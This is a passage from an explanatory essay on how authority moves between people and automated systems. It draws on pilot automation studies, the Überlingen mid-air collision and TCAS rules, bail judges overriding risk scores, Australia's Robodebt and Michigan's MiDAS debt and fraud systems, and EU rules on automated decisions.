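The 16 pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival phase, with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities, from the speed seven times and from the altitude five times. With both on, the figures were zero, four and one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the pilots had said that they at least sometimes practised without these aids. Their main weakness was in breaking off a landing and climbing away, where they made speed errors in 12 of 32 opportunities in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

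Navigation was much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to find their way with radio beacons and a paper chart, and only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Four never set the final approach course printed on the chart, three went below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally does for them.

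Casner and colleagues then secretly disabled the warnings for instrument failures and fed the pilots false readings. When the altimeter or heading indicator in front of them was faulty, nearly all the pilots said something was wrong, but only about two-thirds compared it with the working instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 flew on until the control column began to shake, a warning that the wings are about to lose lift. Half of them set off that warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

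These pilots had no earlier scores for comparison, so the experiment can't show directly that they had got worse. But the pattern matches a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their physical control had held up well, but their mental skills had deteriorated.

Differences in attention may explain some of the difference between the pilots. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether their thoughts were on the flight. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots can maintain their mental skills by closely following what the computer does. That is plausible,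 but this is a correlation among 16 pilots, and the weaker navigators may have been less interested in navigating.

The reassuring half of the result has not held up as well. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a hand-flown landing approach and found long-haul pilots significantly less precise than short-haul ones. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did, so thousands of logged hours are a weak guarantee of hand-flying skill. Long-haul crews rely heavily on automation, but they also make only a few flights a month, so automation may not explain the whole difference.

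The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how hard a sudden return of control can be for pilots. On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was still flying normally, and the pilots needed to do little more than hold it steady. Instead, one of them pulled the nose up until the wings stalled. The crew never worked out what was happening. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. Neither of the two pilots at the controls had trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they faced the kind of takeover Bainbridge had worried about.

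### How the collision alarm gives orders

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the backup if controllers fail. It works without help from the ground. The unit in each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to estimate their distance, altitude, and time to closest approach.

If another aircraft is on course to come too close, TCAS first calls out "traffic, traffic" so that the crew can look for it and get ready. If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is an order to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages to coordinate their advisories, so that if one crew hears "climb", the other hears "descend". The design assumes that pilots begin the manoeuvre within about five seconds.

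These orders work only if both crews follow them, or at least neither does the opposite. On the night of 1 July 2002, one crew followed its order and the other did not.

### Two orders over Überlingen

A Tupolev passenger jet was flying west from Moscow towards Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, under the control of the Zurich centre. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minutes from flight recorders, radar and radio recordings.

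| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 149 | Crew starts discussing an aircraft at the same altitude on the TCAS display | |
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | Controller orders a fast descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 38 | Crew begins to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew keeps descending | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
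| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend, and the crew acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

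One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was approaching from the left. He was working alone because the Swiss air traffic company had for years let one controller rest while the other handled the night traffic. He was also guiding another flight on a second radio frequency. Nothing on the ground showed him that TCAS had ordered the Tupolev to climb.

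The crews died because the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller while the Boeing's crew obeyed its collision alarm, TCAS. Either authority would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the moment of impact, so the Boeing would have passed about 1,110 feet above it if the Boeing had ignored its alarm and stayed level. According to a simulation that Switzerland cited in its comments on the German report, the first TCAS orders would also have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

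Russia disputed the findings about its pilots, arguing that they could not follow the order to climb because they were already at 35,500 feet and the controller had told them of traffic above. This helps explain why they did not change their minds later, but it is less convincing as a reason for not following the first order, which came only two seconds after they began to descend and well before the controller mentioned that traffic. Bahrain, where the Boeing was based, objected that the findings put too much weight on individuals whom the air traffic system had not properly supported.

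### From a disputed rule to a clear one

Even afterwards, people disagreed about what the pilots were supposed to do. The German broadcaster DW reported that European officials pointed to an international document telling pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller. Russian officials said that their pilots were expected to weigh both orders and decide for themselves. Albright argues in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that it was unfair to blame the Russian crew, because American rules clearly put TCAS first but international ones were silent. The German investigators described the international rules, and the national rules and manuals based on them, as incomplete and partly contradictory.

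There had also been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board almost collided in what Albright calls "nearly identical circumstances".

FlightGlobal quotes the investigators' conclusion that the design of TCAS allows "only one procedure" after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets aviation standards, made explicit that pilots must follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

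The controller therefore lost a formal right, but only briefly and in a defined situation, and everyone concerned could read about the change. The pilot's position is almost the reverse of case approval, because the machine decides and the pilot carries out the decision. The pilot may refuse only if a second emergency arises during the first.

Pilots did not always obey TCAS, even with a clear rule. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 that, in radar recordings from around Boston, only about one pilot response in eight was as prompt and as strong as TCAS assumes. Most of the others were in the right direction but slower or gentler, and in roughly a quarter of cases the aircraft moved the opposite way. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and trusted their own eyes, which is risky at night or when a third aircraft is nearby.

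In the simulator, pilots responded to the false engine fire by acting on an alert that they thought they should confirm, while some pilots over Boston did not follow an alarm that they had orders to obey. Rules about who should decide are evidently a poor guide to who actually decides. This may be partly because shutting down an engine agreed with what the pilots already feared, whereas a resolution advisory can contradict what they see out of the window or have just heard from a controller.

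Airbus responded by developing an autopilot mode, first certified on the A380 in 2009, that flies the resolution advisory itself. Instead of flying the manoeuvre, the pilots monitor the autopilot and can disconnect it if something goes wrong. Engineers also revised the TCAS software to reverse its advisories sooner when one of the two aircraft does not comply.

### Why this task could be handed over openly

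The obvious reason for pilots to obey TCAS rather than wait for a controller is lack of time. Over Überlingen, 36 seconds passed between the first TCAS orders and the collision, and in that time a controller would have had to notice the danger, choose a solution and radio it to at least one crew. But urgency alone doesn't settle who should decide. An engine fire is also urgent, yet pilots still want a second indication before they act. In air defence, crews may also have only seconds, but the consequences of a wrong order are different in kind.

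The collision task is also very narrow. TCAS needs the distance, altitude and closing speed of nearby aircraft, and it chooses among a handful of vertical manoeuvres. Everyone on both aircraft wants the same outcome, and everyone can agree afterwards on whether the aircraft missed each other. A needless climb usually takes the aircraft a few hundred feet off its altitude and causes some discomfort. By contrast, a captain deciding whether to divert to another airport has to weigh fuel, weather and a sick passenger, and two good captains may disagree.

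Pilots sometimes have private information, such as a clear view of the other aircraft. In most decisions that would be a reason to let them depart from the machine's advice. The reason is weaker here, because the other crew cannot know that they are about to depart from it and may be maneuvering on the assumption that they won't. The rule to obey the alarm is a little like the rule about which side of the road to drive on. It would be useful even if the controller's solution were on average as good as the machine's, provided that everyone followed the same one. The case for following the bank's program, by contrast, rested on its accuracy.

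It also helped that aviation failures leave records detailed enough to reconstruct a decision, which very few institutions have. After the collision over Überlingen, investigators could time each order and movement to the second and simulate what would have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

Even with these advantages, the clear rule came only after 71 deaths and a near miss that could have killed hundreds. The handover was perhaps easier to accept because it is brief. Once the aircraft are clear of each other, usually within a minute or so, the pilots return to the controller's instructions and the controller resumes separating traffic. The autopilot's share of the flying has no such end point, and much of the flying it does is practice that pilots would need to take over from it.

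## Bail hearings: judges who overrule a more accurate score

For years, judges in the United States have had statistical scores to help them decide whom to release before trial. In the courts that researchers have studied most closely, judges still depart from the recommendation in a fifth to half of cases. The best evidence from one large city suggests that most judges who do this make worse predictions than the score would have made. Greater accuracy is evidently not enough for a machine to be given authority over a decision.

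### Formulas against experts

The idea that a simple formula could beat an expert is much older than machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared an expert's judgement with a formula that a clerk could apply, for predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would break parole. He found about 20 studies that had tried both, and in all but one the formula did at least as well as the expert.

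William Grove and colleagues (2000) later combined 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. The formula was clearly more accurate in just under half of them, the experts were clearly more accurate in eight, and the rest were close to a tie. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview.

Meehl also described a case in which anyone should abandon the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but this one means he won't go. This is the best kind of private information, because nobody doubts the fact or what it implies. Meehl worried that experts would find such exceptions too often, and depart from the formula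 for reasons that were neither certain nor very relevant.

### What the score predicts and what the judge decides

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return, impose conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money as security or, in some places, order detention. Many defendants who can't pay stay in jail, so demanding money often amounts to detaining them.

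Most American courts now use a risk score at bail hearings, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025). One of the most widely used is the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for age and eight facts about criminal history. It rates the risk that a defendant will miss court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. Each jurisdiction sets its own separate formula for turning these ratings into a recommendation.

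The rating predicts what will happen if the defendant goes free. The recommendation also depends on how much risk local officials will tolerate, and the judge can reject it. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court barred judges from treating such a score as decisive. Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision*, interprets that decision as ruling out fully automated bail.

### The simulated gains in New York City

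*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known argument that a program could make better bail decisions than judges. The researchers trained a program on hundreds of thousands of New York City cases and estimated what would have happened if it had decided who was jailed before trial.

A jailed defendant can't miss court or commit a crime outside, so the records don't show whether jailing him was necessary. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the courts' roughly random assignment of cases to judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know how all 90 behaved, so they can remove the ten that the program rates as riskiest and compare the number of failures among the remaining 80 with the number among the strict judge's 80. The program did considerably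 better than the strict judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

This comparison can't test the program's choices among people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For the larger simulation, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released ones with similar records, though they tested how much the results depended on this assumption. In the simulation, the program could cut crime by about a quarter without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by about 42% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

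Judges had also released nearly half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court. Those decisions are hard to defend as leniency, since the same judges were jailing people with much lower risks. But the simulation replaced the judges altogether, which no court was proposing to do.

### What happens when judges get a score

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied a real reform in sentencing rather than bail. In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies and recommending that those with low scores avoid prison or jail. Judges followed that recommendation in only 44% of cases.

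*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on another in four Utah counties. In both trials, judges received the score in randomly selected cases and decided the rest without it.

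| Place | How often judges departed from the recommendation | Evidence that it influenced them |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia (sentencing) | 56% of recommendations to avoid prison or jail | Incarceration 6 points lower just below the score's cut-off than just above it |
| Mid-Atlantic city | 18% of cases: 12% when it was to release, 54% when it was to detain | Release rate nearly 14 points lower once the recommendation changed to "detain" |
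| Dane County | 24.5% of cases | 30.1% when judges did not see it |
| Utah | 51.7% of cases | 57.7% when judges did not see it |

The trials let us estimate how often judges gave way when they disagreed with the recommendation, which the override rate alone doesn't show. In Dane County, the judge's own view differed from the recommendation in about 30.1% of cases, and the decision still differed in 24.5% of cases after the judge had seen it. If seeing the recommendation never pushed a judge away from it, judges gave way in about 19% of disagreements there and, by the same calculation, about 10% in Utah. These figures are estimates of γ, the reliance level that was 100% for the loan officer who signed everything. The Dane County estimate is rough, since sampling error alone would allow anything from about 5% to 30%, but the judges clearly kept most of the real authority.

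Judges in other courts have paid even less attention to the tools. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) found that Pennsylvania judges overwhelmingly ignored a sentencing score introduced in 2020. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

Judges in Virginia seem to have used the score less over time, whereas we would expect from the argument for drift that they would rely on it more as they got used to it. Kentucky told judges in 2011 not to demand money from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that bail practice there changed sharply and then moved back towards old habits. Two cases don't establish a general rule, but neither fits the idea that people slowly stop deciding for themselves.

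### Whether the overrides improve decisions

Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate, because a judge who jails more people than the score recommends will see less crime even if she is no better at predicting it. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many of the 80% with the lowest scores would have missed court or been arrested again. Some of those defendants had been jailed, so their outcomes were unknown. To fill the gap, the researchers used the random assignment of judges and projected from the most lenient ones to what would happen if everyone below a given score went free.

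In a 2025 study by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies*, allowing judges to override the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the score, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The judges saw the recommendations before deciding, so for most of them the score alone did better than a judge with the score's help.

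The court can't easily let only the good judges overrule the score. The good and bad judges overrode it equally often, for similar defendants, and had similar experience and politics. The good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but that was the only notable difference. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to show reliably which group each judge belongs to.

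Results from Dane County seem to contradict this. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that giving the judge the score did not reduce mistaken decisions, and that always following the score would have produced more of them. They counted a decision as mistaken if it required cash bail from someone who would have behaved well, or released without cash bail someone who would not have. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

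Much of the contradiction may come from the local formula's threshold for recommending cash bail. It recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the judge, deciding without it, demanded cash from about 25%. If 15 in every 100 defendants would miss court, a rule that demands cash from 36 must demand it from at least 21 who would have appeared, however well it ranks people by risk. The judge could make as few as ten such mistakes, so the formula could give worse recommendations even if it ranked defendants more accurately. Angelova and colleagues remove this difference by comparing both at the same release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues leave it in because they are testing the recommendation that the court actually received.

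The phrase "more accurate score" in this section's title therefore fits New York and the mid-Atlantic city better than Dane County. In Utah, the recommendation was much more lenient than the judges. Judges who had not seen it required cash bail, contrary to the recommendation, in 52.7% of all cases.

### Why judges overrule the score

Judges might dislike taking advice from a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Some first saw how a statistical model performed. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and so make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it do better than the person.

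Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. If they overruled the score mainly because they had seen it make mistakes, they should have lost faith mostly in recommendations to release, because those are the ones whose failures become public. The law there favours release, which probably explains some of the difference. Utah's judges fit the theory better, but they demanded cash about as readily when they had not seen the recommendation, so the score's mistakes can't be the reason.

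Private information explains the judges' successes better than their failures. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than a program trained to imitate their decisions from the facts in the score, which suggests that they were using other information. In a survey, they gave more weight than other judges to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford. Most of the cases that the weaker judges treated as exceptions were not exceptions, as Meehl feared. These judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and their decisions put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

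Judges may also have aims that the score leaves out. In Virginia, being under 30 added 13 points to the score, while five or more earlier spells in prison or jail added nine. Youth does predict reoffending, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the score raised the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. They found no robust evidence that the reform reduced reoffending. The 2024 version of their paper, in the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, concludes that strictly following the score would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened young people's sentences.

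Some of the judges' aims deserve less respect than others. In the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, where the law lets judges consider only misconduct before trial, the results were similar across defendants of different ages, races and charges. Other aims therefore probably don't explain much about those bail decisions, though they explain a good deal about sentencing in Virginia.

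Ashesh Rambachan applied a more lenient test to New York's judges, asking whether any reasonable set of preferences could explain their choices. Even so, at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*. The 20% is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with the 90% from the other city.

### What judges learn and what they are blamed for

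Bail judges can learn from only some of their overrides. A judge who releases a defendant against advice may well hear about it if the defendant commits a crime, but a judge who jails a defendant against advice never learns how that person would have behaved if released. The override rates and mix of cases in the mid-Atlantic city imply that a little over half of all overrides there were decisions to jail.

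Public blame is just as lopsided, and a recommendation can change who gets it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, a Minneapolis Fed working paper by the economist Alex Albright (2025), separates the effect of a recommendation from the effect of information. Kentucky's judges could already see each defendant's risk level before June 2011, when a reform added a recommendation not to require money bail if the level was low or moderate. The recommendation gave no new prediction to judges who had been using the levels. Albright estimated from cases in which risk levels changed but recommendations didn't that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusted for the rest. The recommendation alone made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

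Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a program to see that such a person is low risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if something goes wrong. The result fits this explanation well, although a judge might also follow a recommendation because she thinks it reflects what the court system wants.

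In Virginia, a separate score for people convicted of sex offences could recommend longer sentences but never shorter ones, yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score made it less politically risky for judges to be lenient, as several judges had told them in interviews.

Fear of blame can also make judges follow recommendations more often without making their decisions more accurate. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

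Virginia imposed no penalty for departing from the score, and Stevenson and Doleac doubt that such tools can change much without one. A bank could discipline an officer whose overrides lost money, but courts are reluctant to discipline judges this way because judges need to be independent. People are therefore unusually likely to keep real authority over bail. In Kentucky, the risk calculation stayed the same, and the authority that judges did give up went largely to the officials who had decided that "moderate" risk should mean no money bail.

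### Whether bail is a bounded task

Defenders of the judges can reply that deciding bail is a different task from prediction, which the score does better. A bounded task needs an agreed way to measure success, and people don't agree on how to weigh a defendant's liberty against a possible crime.

The disagreement is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that jailing someone prevents any crime he would have committed, and that a crime is *k* times as bad as jailing someone who would have behaved. If his chance of committing a crime is *p*, jailing him does less expected harm when

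*pk* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If a crime by a released defendant is as bad as jailing someone who would not have committed one, the judge should jail defendants whose risk is above 50%. If the crime is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20%. A defendant with a 30% risk would be released under the first view and jailed under the second, and even a perfect prediction of his risk would not settle which view is right. A judge may also refuse, out of fairness, to count a defendant's youth against him, even if doing so makes the prediction more accurate.

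This is a good argument against letting a program set *k*, but a weaker defence of the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city. The comparison there uses each judge's own release rate, however strict she is, and most judges could have released as many people with less misconduct. The law had also made their task about as bounded as a bail decision can be. So a court could reasonably let judges decide how much risk to accept while giving the score more weight in determining who is riskiest.

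But ranking people by risk may be the wrong way to choose among them. Imai and colleagues point out that a score predicts what a defendant will do without cash bail, but doesn't predict whether cash bail would change it. Two defendants may each have a 30% chance of rearrest without cash bail. Requiring it might prevent one from offending but make the other more likely to offend, perhaps because he loses his job while he looks for the money. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that account for the possible outcomes with and without cash bail and the value placed on each. Their paper gives a way to evaluate such scores but does not build one for courts to use, and someone would still have to choose the values.

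For now, a judge has a good reason to depart from the ranking if they can tell which defendants a particular bail condition would help. The better judges in the mid-Atlantic city were much more likely than their colleagues to order addiction treatment or mental health counselling, and less likely to require money bail.

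## Government debt decisions and laws that require a human

American bail judges kept most of their authority even where a score predicted better than they did. In Australia, the government gave a computer program authority over welfare debts after its own analysis had shown that the program's method usually produced the wrong amount. Officials had been better at the task, but the government expected the program to handle far more cases for less money.

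### How averaging produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services used from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. People on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on that fortnight's earnings. Tax office records showed only what each employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole financial year. If the two records disagreed and the recipient didn't explain why, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit the person had received in a fortnight, the program recorded a debt.

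Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight for the other half. She correctly reports no earnings while on the benefit. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which the program averages to $1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 a fortnight. The program therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received the benefit. Although she owes nothing, it bills her for $5,850 plus the scheme's 10% penalty, a total of $6,435.

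Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Officials had occasionally used it before, usually when the recipient agreed that her income had been regular. In 2014, while still planning the scheme, the department compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand. Just over 95% of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the findings of the later public inquiry. That figure includes debts that were only slightly too high or too low, so it doesn't mean that 95% of the people owed nothing, but it leaves little doubt that calculating debts by hand was more accurate.

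### The check that the department removed

For years, the department had compared its records with the tax office's. It used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year for an officer to review. The officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide details of the recipient's pay. The officer could therefore get private information that the tax data lacked.

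According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the inquiry's overview, the department replaced this review with a letter to the recipient, who had to go online and show that the employer's figure was misleading. She might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

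Many people never responded to the department's attempts to contact them, including about 60% of recipients in a 2015 pilot. Others logged on and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the program would then average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging. By then the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it had once reviewed in a year.

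Having a human in the loop did not stop the scheme from raising debts based on averaged income. Staff ran it by hand from July 2015, before the online system was ready, and used averages when recipients didn't reply. In early 2017, after a public outcry, the responsible minister put back a manual step before the program could average anyone's income. Over the next three financial years, staff and software still used averaging to calculate between 52% and 66% of debts. The new step did not restore the earlier protection, which was an officer's duty to find out what the employer had actually paid.

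Some staff saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. She wrote to the head of the department a year later, and the inquiry found that the head had failed to engage with her concerns.

### Why the government chose a worse method

The branch that designed Robodebt was under pressure to process more cases. The 2015 budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing 866,857 possible overpayments. (All dollar amounts for Robodebt are Australian.) The department could pursue that many only by keeping its staff out of most cases. Nobody seems to have argued that the program would calculate debts more accurately than an officer.

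The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". A royal commission is Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change, so most ministers approved a transfer of authority without knowing about it.

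This partly fits the argument that authority moves without anyone choosing to hand it over, since Cabinet never debated whether a program should decide who owed money. But "practical necessity" is too generous a description of what some officials did, because they understood well what they were proposing, and the Commission concluded that one of them had deliberately misled Cabinet.

The scheme cost more than it saved. The government had budgeted for $4.77 billion in savings but, according to the Attorney-General's Department summary, it saved about $406 million and spent $971 million on running and closing the scheme. Some of that money went on temporary staff, who were needed because the online system worked so badly. The government also agreed to refund $746 million to some 381,000 people and to write off another $1.75 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further $475 million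 in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

Unlike bail judges, who never learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, Robodebt's managers had evidence of their errors. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly told them that an average could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings. It corrected the individual cases and kept using the method, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level. When one recipient went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case. In November it stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts, after the government's second most senior law officer had advised that the method couldn't support them.

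### Michigan's fraud findings

A similar failure occurred in the United States, where the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) decided who could receive unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that the system ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007. The state's unemployment agency later admitted that MiDAS had falsely accused about 20,000 people in that period. Some of them faced criminal charges.

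MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in a little under two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of the findings were wrong. That rate applies to cases the computer decided by itself (Associated Press, 2017). The agency also reviewed about 28,000 findings in which people had played some part, and the error rate was lower but still significant. People probably caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

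The 93% is the share of accusations that were false, and a system can have that record while being very accurate overall. In an invented example, 100 of every 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a program catches all 100 but also accuses 1,329 honest people. It has judged 98.7% of claims correctly, but 93% of its accusations are false. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy could think the program was an excellent fraud detector. This problem arises whenever a machine searches a large population for something rare.

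The agency announced in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Bridge Michigan gives a higher figure of 40,000 wrongly flagged people and reports that the designers intended MiDAS to run without human oversight. The state has since chosen Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. There is less evidence about motive than in Australia, but leaving people out of the process is hard to explain as an attempt to judge fraud more accurately.

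### When a score counts as the decision

After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that Australia consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and rules and algorithms open to expert scrutiny. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Neither recommendation would require a person to decide each case. According to a critical opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), Australia already uses an assessment program whose decisions human assessors can't override, and the disability insurance agency plans a similar system to calculate support packages. Even a tribunal, it says, can only send a case back to the system for another assessment. If this is right, the assessors have lost formal authority as well as real authority.

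Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This works as a prohibition, with exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The safeguards generally include a right to have a human intervene and to contest the result.

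The prohibition covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a bank could try to escape it by having an officer sign whatever the program recommends. European data protection authorities had already advised that such a signature doesn't count unless the officer has the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union then considered a case in which one company ran the program and another signed the decision.

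In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

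The Court rejected this defence. A German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score was low. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank would have to give one but lack the information, and SCHUFA, having decided nothing, would have no duty to provide it.

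This is close to a legal test of real authority. The bank had the formal right to lend to anyone it liked, but the Court focused on what normally determined the outcome. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. If banks had lent to half of the people with low scores, the Court would presumably have ruled differently.

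But the test measures agreement, and as with the loan officer, agreement doesn't show who decides. A bank's officers might have refused nearly all the same applicants without seeing the score. This hardly matters to the applicant, who needs to know why her score was low either way. It would matter more to a regulator checking whether the officers were doing anything useful.

Article 22 would not necessarily have stopped Robodebt either. It lets European governments authorise automated decisions by law if they provide safeguards. Robodebt's recipients could correct the figures and appeal, yet most people in the pilot never responded. A right to contest a decision leaves it to the person harmed to challenge it, and that person may be the last to find out about it.

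### Rules for the person who oversees

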